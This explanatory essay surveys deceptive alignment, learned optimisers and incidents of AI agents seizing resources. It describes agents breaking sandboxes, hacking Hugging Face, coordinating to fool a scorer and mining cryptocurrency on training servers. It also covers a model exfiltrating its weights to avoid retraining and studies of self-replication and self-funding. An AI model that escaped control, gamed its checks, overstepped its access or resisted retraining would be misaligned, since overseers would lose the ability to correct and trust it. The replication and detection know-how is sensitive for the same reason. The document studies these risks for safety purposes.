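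The results of a selective search depend on its selection criteria. A search for strong chess programs will favour ones that look ahead, and these are already agents within the game. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues more generally that any search through a space rich enough to contain agents may produce one by accident, because a good way to solve a problem is often to find something that can itself search for solutions.

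In 2019 Hubinger and four co-authors described the neural-network version of this idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Hubinger explained in a 2021 interview with AXRP that they count a system as an optimiser if it is "internally doing some sort of search according to some objective". Gradient descent meets this definition because it searches for weights that reduce error. The network it produces may or may not meet it. For example, a network that guides a robot through mazes could learn to compare possible routes, or it could learn a simple habit such as following the left-hand wall.

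If the network learns to search, its objective may differ from the one the developers used in training. Suppose every exit in the training mazes had a green sign. A network that searched for routes to green signs would do just as well in training as one that searched for exits. But in a maze where the green sign was away from the exit, the sign-seeking network would go to the sign instead of the exit.

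Observers often can't tell from a program's behaviour alone whether it is running a search internally. The program that collected keys instead of opening chests might have planned routes to the keys, or just moved towards any nearby key. Only a planner would be likely to find a new way to get keys in an unfamiliar setting.

Hubinger and his co-authors were most concerned about what they called deceptive alignment. A learned optimiser might have a long-term objective of its own and understand that training changes its weights when it performs badly. It would then have a reason to do what the developers wanted during training, so that its objective was preserved and it could pursue that objective afterwards.

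### Would a hidden subagent know about the outside world?

An agent inside a network could try to free itself only if it knew that something existed outside. Cohen and Hutter argue against this for imitation learners, which are programs trained on records of human behaviour to predict what a person would do.

They were responding to a worry that Yudkowsky raised in 2008. Predicting people well takes many decisions about what to think about, so part of the predictor might become a "subagent" that makes these decisions to improve the predictor's accuracy. More computing power would help, so the subagent might try to seize control of the world to get it.

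Cohen and Hutter point out that any agent needs a model of what its actions do. They compare two:

- In Model N, the subagent's choices affect only the calculation it is part of, and nothing after that calculation ends matters.
- In Model M, its choices affect a physical computer on Earth, and through it the rest of the world.

Both models fit everything the subagent has experienced, because computers are built so that a calculation affects the outside world only through its output. Model M needs an extra component, a link between the subagent's choices and the physical machine, so by Occam's razor the subagent should prefer Model N. It would then have no reason to look for unusual ways to affect the outside world, such as causing faults in the hardware, and so would never discover that they worked.

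Cohen and Hutter agree that a program that predicts people must know a great deal about Earth, including its computers, but they say this knowledge doesn't provide the link. To choose between actions, the subagent must be able to work out what would happen if it took each one, but a description of Earth includes only the actions the subagent actually takes.

The premise about past experience is convincing when a network trains on stored data. The network makes a prediction, the training program adjusts its weights, and nothing the network does affects which example comes next. The premise fails once the network's outputs influence its later inputs. A chatbot's answer affects what the user types next, and an agent that runs a command sees the result. In these cases, Model N, as Cohen and Hutter define it, no longer accounts for everything the network observes.

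Their argument from simplicity is weaker. Gradient descent does not weight possible models by their length, and training text contains many descriptions of language models and how developers train them. Those descriptions could make the missing link easier to learn, although without feedback the subagent would still gain nothing by using it.

Cohen and Hutter's separate answer to deceptive alignment is that training should gradually turn a deceptive subagent's weights to more useful work. The subagent would have to let another part of the network produce accurate imitations throughout training. Its only useful contribution would be to approve them, and a component that always approved would do this equally well. They compare the subagent to a network's ability to recognise the artists behind recordings, which will gradually disappear if developers go on to train the network only to identify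 the subjects of pictures. They admit that this is not a "knockdown argument", particularly for networks that reuse the same weights for different purposes.

They also consider a network that learns to reason about means and ends because people do. Suppose it works out how someone might manufacture computers by sending emails and using a bank account. The network can use this plan to predict what the person would type, but making the plan doesn't send any emails. In a system without tools, someone would have to connect planning to acting. An agent program does this by carrying out the commands its language model writes.

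Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitation. They regard capable agents that plan over long periods, including those trained by reinforcement learning, as a serious danger. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for its results, whether or not a person would have acted the same way. Developers usually first train the language models behind today's agents to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to make them better at completing tasks. An agent built this way has a record of its effects on a computer and a reason to learn from it.

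## Have AI systems taken computing power or left their environments unasked?

Developers now run large numbers of agents built on language models, and in several incidents since 2024 such agents have taken resources or crossed boundaries unasked. These incidents are the most direct evidence on Altair's first two claims. Tests in which researchers tell a system to copy itself measure what it can do when instructed, which is a different question.

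An agent might take resources because they help with the assigned task, because they raise its score, or because they will still be useful after the task ends. Only an agent with a goal beyond its current task has much use for lasting independence from its host. The best evidence of motive is usually the agent's transcript, which records its actions and the reasoning it wrote before taking them.

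### A program that extended its own time limit

The Tokyo company Sakana AI reported an early and mild case in August 2024. Its AI Scientist program used language models to propose machine-learning experiments, write the code, run it and write up the results. Sakana limited how long each experiment could run. When some experiments took too long, the program edited the code to extend the limit instead of making them faster. In another run it wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of processes grew until people stopped them.

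In the first case, the program evidently extended the limit so that the experiment could finish. It didn't have to break into anything, because the limit was in code it could edit. If the operating system had enforced the limit from outside the program, as Linux does for groups of processes, the same edit would have had no effect.

### ROME's mining and its outbound connection

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained ROME, a language model for software work. During reinforcement learning, ROME attempted programming tasks in sandboxes, and automatic tests scored the results.

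Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. They included attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses large amounts of computation to earn digital money. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals in several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, it found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code.

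The team reports that ROME opened a connection from a training server to an outside address, which could have let someone control the server remotely despite the filters on incoming traffic. ROME also diverted some of the graphics processors (GPUs) meant for training to cryptocurrency mining. No prompt asked for either action, and the tasks required neither.

The team calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, but doesn't identify a goal that mining would have helped with. Automatic tests of code wouldn't score an agent higher for earning cryptocurrency. The matching timestamps are good evidence that ROME's commands caused the traffic, and they make an ordinary intruder unlikely. They are weaker evidence of what ROME was trying to do, because they would look much the same if, for example, it had installed software containing a hidden mining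 program. The account includes no quotations from ROME's reasoning and no figures for how often the mining happened or how much processor time it took.

The team noticed because the firewall monitored the traffic itself. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes comparing agents' recorded actions with promises about what they will do, and explains that this check might have missed both of ROME's actions. The check could flag the connection only if ROME had opened it through a tool that records the destination. A connection opened inside an ordinary command could go unrecorded, as could a change in how the processors were used.

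### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest incident happened during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's own technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on the same day, both describe it in detail. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote the latter with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

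In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to use one specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, without direct internet access, and intended them to have no contact with one another. About 95 percent of the agents involved in the incident ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its filters against hacking switched off.

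The behaviour had begun two months earlier, in training. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't reach. It tried to get internet access through the server that supplied agents with software packages, failed, and left a file there by accident. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note on the server asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until the server became a message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet through the server.

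OpenAI had several warnings. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the package server. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the server to exchange messages and move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents crashed the server. OpenAI then discovered the takeover, switched to a fresh server and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise that a message board had existed.

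On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed traces of other agents on the new server and left a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Some of these agents gained control of a machine that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, and used it for easier access to the internet. On 10 July, one agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, which users had accidentally exposed online. The next day, agents broke into Hugging Face's own systems. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.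 About 700 agents took part, including more than 90 percent of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasised that OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this. Hugging Face shut the intruders out on 13 July and announced the breach three days later. OpenAI then asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, while investigating an unrelated alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service.

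### What were the agents after?

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR studied about 1,300 transcripts and concluded that this was a secondary motive. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, and within hours they worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task.

The agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw, so they did not simply submit these flags. OpenAI was not running that check, and the flags alone would have earned full marks. According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for records showing how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*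 (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, also reports this as the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning. Other agents hoped to find solutions, or to obtain credentials and infrastructure that the group could share.

On either account, the agents were trying to get a better score. One agent, which coordinated much of the group's research into fooling the scorer, sent other agents to find out whether Hugging Face's machines were also serving the ExploitGym tasks. When they found no connection, the coordinator seemed to drop the attack, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may just have run out of budget. An agent that valued control of other people's servers for its own sake would have had no reason to drop the attack at that point.

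Some of the agents' reasoning closely resembles a comparison of expected utilities. The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down, so no agent could watch it. Several agents left behind scripts that would report to the message board when the scorer started. Such a script could spoil the result of the agent that left it, and only the other agents would benefit. One agent prepared a more ambitious script, then estimated that it would help in fewer than 5 percent of cases and that the risk was perhaps more than 20 percent. It deleted the script minutes before submitting.

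Other agents accepted the risk, and some crashed their own runs while gathering information for the group. The agent that had started the message board gave its notes to another agent, which had the same task and a larger remaining budget. A simple drive for self-preservation would not easily explain this behavior. It makes more sense if an agent wants the scorer beaten and doesn't mind who beats it. The agents may also have cooperated simply because OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents when it gave them a tool for doing so.

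On 19 July, agents gained administrator-level control over part of OpenAI's research cluster. OpenAI's account, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, describes five agents that built on the work of others to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. They too seem to have been after a score, since they retrieved the grading code. In one run that day, agents using a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. The access had outlasted the agents that first obtained it, although nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they left the keys and code in order to preserve it.

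### Did the agents work it out or learn it?

When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that training had sometimes rewarded this sort of behaviour. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a reward. Another had to set the time on a social media post, but the page had no option for that. It discovered that its browser had full control of the machine and changed the time that way. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model.

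The agents may therefore have been at least partly repeating what had worked before, without working out that more access would be useful. Unlike the ideal agents in the power-seeking theorems, a trained agent can learn this behaviour because it happened to earn a reward, whether or not the agent plans far ahead. The result is the same for the server's owner, but a learned habit may not carry over to situations unlike those in training.

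No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests (22 percent), but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join. When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with the instructions and agent program from Codex, its coding product, the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall to less than 1 percent of its earlier level.

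### How reliable is the evidence about motive?

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period METR could examine and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. Most transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. METR found that Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the team was not confident that they would have noticed if Sol had lied.

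The agents had also altered some of the evidence. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that showed one command when the agent had actually run another. The entries METR found were obvious, small-scale tests and part of the effort to fool the automatic scorer. METR saw few signs that agents were trying to deceive people.

Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the LessWrong version of the report, objected that the investigation was much too narrow. It did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or what the agents would have done in other circumstances. One commenter thought nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI had the right to redact it. Another pointed to an agent that had refused to take part, writing that the attack was "malicious activity" that it should avoid.

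Many agents wrote openly about fooling the scorer, so the evidence that this was a motive is strong despite these limitations. The evidence that they had no other, longer-term motive is weaker, because a reader inclined to take the agents' side would be likely to miss one.

### When the internet was open by design

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. It set them a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Seven models made 122 attempts in all.

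In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often agents would do this elsewhere.

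That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. An agent also left public offers to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

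The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it three days later, when its security team saw data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete the challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led them to believe that they could succeed only by going outside the test. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended. Nobody had told them what they must not do on the internet. None of them tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

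It was unclear at first whether the agents understood that their targets were real. In October, AISI reported that it had replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. This did not reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. This is the gap Turner described between knowing what people want and doing it.

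The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the power of the new models. This is unlikely in the OpenAI case, because Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. In the British case, a government institute reported a failure of its own monitoring.

In July, Anthropic disclosed incidents from its own testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR described them as similar cases, in which agents escaped from sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. In September, the testing company Irregular reported that agents had switched the model they were running on. This is closer to self-improvement than the other incidents because it changes the agent itself.

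### How far do the cases support Altair?

The best-documented cases differ in what the agents took, which boundaries they crossed and why:

| Case | What the agents sought | Boundary crossed | Apparent aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana's AI Scientist, 2024 | More running time | None, since it could edit the limit | The task |
| ROME, 2025 | Processors for mining | Network rules and permitted use of the servers | Unknown |
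| OpenAI's agents in training, May 2026 | Missing files and internet access | Network restrictions | The task |
| OpenAI's agents in testing, July 2026 | Credentials, information and other people's machines | Sandboxes, Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's research cluster | The score |
| The British test, July 2026 | Accounts and influence over a software project | The scope of the test, but not the sandbox | The task |

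Agents posted on OpenAI's message board using only their ordinary permission to install packages, and *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* leaves open whether the agents or the set-up were at fault for that part. There is no such doubt about the break-in at Hugging Face.

The cases support the idea that agents with very different tasks will look for useful resources that nobody gave them, but those resources were seldom processors. An agent with an impossible hacking task gains far more from learning how the scorer works than from thinking faster. This fits Omohundro's principle that an agent should get whatever would help its goal most at the margin. ROME is the only case in the table where an agent diverted its host's processors to another use, and it is also the case with the least evidence about motive.

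The cases fit Altair's "will" less well. Agents overstepped in only 10 of AISI's 122 runs, and only about 1,200 of OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents joined the message board. Intelligence alone doesn't explain which agents joined, because many that joined and many that didn't were running on the same model. The difference was largely whether their task was possible and how long they could work on it. The behaviour also doesn't require the most capable models. ROME solved 57 percent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of programming ability on which the best models have since done far better.

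Agents have tried to get past their hosts' limits and have sometimes succeeded. This supports Altair's "may", but only in the narrow sense of leaving a sandbox. In the July attack, the agents were pursuing a score that only the host could award. Leaving for good would have meant giving up that score, so in terms of the earlier comparison, V(out) was lower than V(stay). The agents also depended on OpenAI's servers throughout. OpenAI stopped training and running the research model entirely on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed.

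If an agent kept its access after securing its score, that would be much better evidence that it wanted independence. The July attack could not provide this evidence because the agents were stopped too early. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs, before they had found a way to fool the scorer and submitted their answers.

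## Could an AI agent obtain and keep computing power of its own?

An agent that runs only on its developer's servers stops when the developer shuts it down, even if it has broken into other machines. To continue after a shutdown, it would need a working copy on hardware the developer doesn't control. That copy would depend on a new host, and the agent would have to keep it running there.

Researchers have tested whether AI systems can obtain and keep their own computing power, but nearly always by telling them to, so most of the evidence concerns ability rather than inclination. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings on inclination, including that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though the ability it measured rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.

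Models have tried to copy themselves when researchers gave them a strong reason to. In a 2024 experiment, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in the control condition. In a 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues gave language models access to a cluster of machines and put them under operational pressure. More than half of the models tried to replicate. Air and colleagues conclude that current systems may not yet have a lasting motive to copy themselves.

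### The four parts of replication

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, a set of tests from AISI, divided the ability to replicate into four parts:

1. Obtaining resources, such as money and computing power.
2. Copying the model's weights out of the place where its developer keeps them.
3. Getting a copy to run on new hardware.
4. Keeping that copy running for a long time.

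Black and colleagues wrote 86 tasks in 20 families to cover these parts, and tried them on five of the then-leading models. The models could rent machines from cloud providers, write programs that spread themselves, and take model weights protected by simple security. They had trouble passing the identity checks that many companies require of new customers and setting up agents that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues judged that none of the five posed a credible threat of self-replication, but that the ability could soon emerge if models improved in these areas or had human help.

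The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. The measure was "pass@10", which is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. That is a generous standard. If the attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds only 7 percent of the time already reaches it:

1 − 0.93^10 = 0.52

An agent that succeeded at each of the four parts at that rate, with one try at each, would complete all four about once in 40,000 attempts. A real agent could retry most steps until they worked, though a failed identity check might close the account. Black and colleagues tested the parts separately, never as a full sequence, so their results don't show how often a real agent would complete all four.

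### Copying to a machine that is already open

In a 2025 study, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the third part as one continuous job. According to Air and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model with about 32 billion parameters, or weights, set up a working copy of itself in 70 percent of the study's trials. The result seemed alarming because many international statements on AI safety list self-replication among the few red lines that AI systems should not cross.

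The Fudan result is less alarming because the researchers had given the agent direct access to the target machine. Any system administrator can copy files to a computer she controls and start a program there. Qwen2.5-32B is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and the agent had no need to steal them. The experiment therefore left out the first two parts of the RepliBench list, and the 70 percent figure measures how well the model could install software. Air and colleagues still take the result as evidence that this step was within reach of a freely available model.

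### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade added the missing step, getting into the target. In their main experiment, published in May 2026, an agent started on one machine and received a single instruction to break into another, obtain login details and install a full copy of a model and its agent program there. They counted a run as a success if the copy answered requests.

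Excluding runs in which the model refused the task, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs (81 percent) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36 (33 percent). Opus 4.6 refused 4 times. GPT-5.4 refused 46 times, so it succeeded in 15 percent of all its runs.

Claude and GPT did not copy themselves. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, customers reach both models over the internet and the models have no access to their own weights, so the agents installed the open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. An agent that did this of its own accord would face the problem Salib described, because it would be launching a successor with different weights and perhaps different goals. The smaller open models in the experiment copied their own weights.

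The results also show which step held the older models back:

| Model | Weights it copied | Took full control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 58% | 33% |

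Opus 4 took over the target every time but usually failed to transfer the weights. Nearly all the progress over the following nine months was in installing and starting the model, which is ordinary technical work that developers want their models to do well. It would be hard to train an agent to set up AI servers for customers without also making it better at this.

The break-ins were easy by design. Each target had one simple weakness and none of the defences companies normally add, such as intrusion detection. It also stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them, and the instruction named the machine to attack. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find a vulnerable server with suitable GPUs and enough disk space. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main bottleneck, but they didn't test it.

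Researchers tested whether a copy could make further copies. After one instruction at the start, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. This showed that copies can spread this way, but a separate experiment with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gives a better idea of how often they would. The success rate was 19 percent for the first copy, 9 percent for a copy of that copy, and 6 percent for the next. With one attempt at each stage, about one chain in a thousand would reach the third copy.

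A replicator can still spread with a low success rate. If 6 percent of attempts succeed, a copy that makes about 16 attempts before anyone shuts it down will on average replace itself, and one that makes more will multiply. At the third stage the model refused in 327 of 421 runs. If those count as failures, the success rate falls to 1.4 percent, and a copy needs about 70 attempts to replace itself on average.

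### Running on stolen hardware

In June, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built a worm, a program that spreads between computers without human help. Older worms carried a fixed list of weaknesses to exploit, so owners could stop them by repairing those weaknesses. This one used an open-weight language model to work out how to attack each computer it encountered.

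Guan and colleagues released it on an isolated network of 33 machines with common weaknesses. Over 15 week-long runs, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines (62 percent), and the longest chain of copies reached seven generations. It also exploited three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training ended, by reading the published warnings about them.

Suitable hardware was scarce, so the worm divided the work. When it took over a machine with a good GPU, it installed the model there. Copies on weaker machines, such as household devices, sent their queries to the nearest copy that could run the model. No outside AI company supplied any of the reasoning, so none could have cut the worm off.

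The model would probably have done much worse without the elaborate agent program that Guan and colleagues gave it. Models small enough for a single GPU tend to repeat failed attempts, forget what they have found and lose track of which machine they are connected to. The program compensated by splitting the work into stages, keeping records for the model and supplying technical information when needed.

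People designed, instructed and launched every system in these experiments. The experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals doing the same than about AI acting by itself. The difference matters for Altair's second claim because a worm that a criminal releases may end up under nobody's control, but it has not freed itself from a host that wanted to keep it.

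### Televisions and ovens

An agent may not need an expensive GPU either. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report experiments at Anthropic on whether small models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices. They argue that such a replicator would be hard to stop because it would have no central point to shut off, although it would probably take days to double in number.

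In one experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters managed to get a model running on 8 of 9 types of unfamiliar hardware. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes another, in which the researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for Google's Gemma 4, which has 26 billion parameters, so they split the model across all 15.

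It worked, but the boxes produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 34,000 a day. At that speed, a task that needed a million tokens of reasoning would take a month.

The third experiment tested whether a worm could spread between machines. Zhou and Freeman's team put it on one of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a model working on each. Among the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole process, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, though Zhou and Freeman call this a rough estimate.

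Small models also did better when they left notes for later copies. Nolan reports that success at the set-up task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. This is a modest kind of self-improvement, since only the information available to the models changed, not their weights.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes the study's limits and the objections to it. The imitation devices let anyone in without a login, so Zhou and Freeman treat their success rate as an upper bound. The devices were also too small to run the model that directed the copying, so it ran on a separate server. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He also pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched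 the programs and told them to spread.

Kurtzer is right that the study did not test hacking or inclination. Other studies have tested hacking, and Guan and colleagues' worm broke into household devices. The worm's reliance on a separate server is a more serious limitation. Switching off that server would have stopped the worm on all eight machines, so the experiment had an off switch, which a real replicator is supposed to lack. Gemma's run on the television boxes suggests that a worm could do without the server, but its model would run extremely slowly.

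### Can a copy pay its own way?

An agent that steals its hardware keeps it only until the owner notices. Renting is safer, since a cloud company has no reason to cut off a customer who pays and follows the rules, but the agent needs a source of money to pay the rent.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, examine agents that earn enough to pay for their own servers. Their condition for an agent to support itself is that its expected revenue, E[R], at least covers the cost of operating:

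E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(servers) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

The last term covers work that fails and has to be done again, which can be a large expense for an unreliable agent.

A simple illustration shows how growth depends on the margin between the two sides. Air and colleagues put the rent of one A100, a data-centre GPU that can run Qwen3.6-27B, at $1 to $2 an hour, or up to $48 a day. The other numbers here are invented. Suppose a copy costs $48 a day to run and earns $60, so that it saves $12 a day. If it costs $240 to start another copy, then

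days between copies = 240 / (60 − 48) = 20

If every copy does this, the population doubles about every 20 days, and a single copy becomes more than 260,000 within a year. With the costs unchanged, different earnings give very different results:

| Daily earnings per copy | Daily saving | Time for the population to double |
|---|---|---|
| $72 | $24 | 10 days |
| $60 | $12 | 20 days |
| $50 | $2 | 120 days |
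| $48 | $0 | Never |
| $40 | −$8 | The population shrinks once savings run out |

The doubling time halves if each copy's daily earnings rise by a fifth, from $60 to $72, and growth stops if they fall by a fifth, to $48. Growth would tend to lower earnings, because the copies would compete for the same work. For 260,000 copies to keep earning $60 a day each, customers would have to spend almost $16 million a day on their work.

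Shutdowns matter as much as money. Qu and colleagues write the condition for a population to persist as

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

which means that new copies must appear faster than others disappear. In the example, each copy needs 20 days to save for the next. If defenders closed 3.4 percent of copies a day, half would be gone by then, and the survivors could only replace the ones that had been lost. Cloud companies would not have to find every copy quickly to stop the population from growing. They would need to find the typical copy within a few weeks.

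The first condition doesn't apply to a worm running on hijacked machines, because its victims pay for the power and hardware. The second still applies, and the worm is more likely to attract attention.

### How close are self-funding agents?

Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence. Most current agents are at the first, where a person supplies the accounts and computing power. At the second, an agent holds its own money and covers its costs, but its host can still shut it down however much it has. At the third, it can start copies of itself on other hosts, and at the fourth, it can also adapt its own methods and code to changing conditions.

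They argue that the components for all four levels already exist. A cryptocurrency wallet belongs to whoever holds its secret key, whether or not that is a person, and some AI services and cloud companies accept payment in cryptocurrency. People have already had OpenClaw trade and do freelance work. An agent program also doesn't need to include a model. It could copy only its instructions, memory and code to a new server and pay an AI company to run the model. This would make the agent easy to move, but the company could close its account.

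The evidence that agents can earn a steady income is much weaker, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge. Some benchmarks suggest that agents produce enough value to cover their costs on a range of tasks, but these are mostly single jobs that someone else has chosen and set up. A business also has to find customers, handle complaints and adjust when prices change. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, enough to rent an A100 at the lowest price Air and colleagues give but not at the highest, and the report gives no information on whether the income lasted.

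People might build such agents for profit. Qu and colleagues expect that early versions would share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer part of their surplus, since developers gain nothing from agents that keep all their earnings. A shared wallet would also give the developer some control, because the developer could withdraw the money to stop the agents from reproducing. The most commercially attractive arrangements therefore don't give agents the most independence.

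### The strongest models are the hardest to move

The models that have copied themselves in these experiments are small. Nolan reports that some of the most capable models, called frontier models, may have more than 5 trillion parameters, and that they have to run in data centres, where their developers can watch them and switch them off.

The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B take up about 119 gigabytes, and the model runs on two H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. A model with 5 trillion parameters, at the same number of bytes per parameter, would need about 61 H100s just to hold its weights. Renting those chips at the same prices would cost roughly $3,700 to $5,900 a day, around a hundred times as much as the copy in the earlier example. An extremely capable agent might earn that, but it would first have to get its weights out of the company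 that guards them.

Household devices can't make up the difference. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Anthropic's comparison with Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, mostly cheap television boxes. All of Kimwolf would provide about as much computing power as 40 H100s. An agent with a good income could rent that much for $2,400 to $3,800 a day, so it would have little reason to hijack so many devices.

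These obstacles could weaken over time. Air and colleagues note that a capable system might train a smaller model to imitate it, or find more efficient ways to run. Small open models are also catching up with older large ones. In their test, Qwen3.6-27B running on a single A100 did as well as GPT-5.4, and better than any Claude or GPT model they tested from 2025. But the leading models have also improved, and defenders can use those models to find and repair weaknesses before a small model exploits them.

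### What defenders would notice

A replicating model can be conspicuous because it has to move tens or hundreds of gigabytes to each new machine and keep the processor busy for long periods. Stanciuc reports that internet providers could detect large transfers between household devices that don't normally exchange data, and could then quarantine the customers involved. These signs are less useful in a data centre, where customers move large models and run them all day.

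A self-replicating agent is likely to outpace defenders in data centres but not elsewhere. Each copy in Air and colleagues' experiments took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically take 10 days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 report they cite from the security firm Mandiant. A worm on television boxes would need a day or more for each copy, giving defenders more time to respond, although many owners never update these devices.

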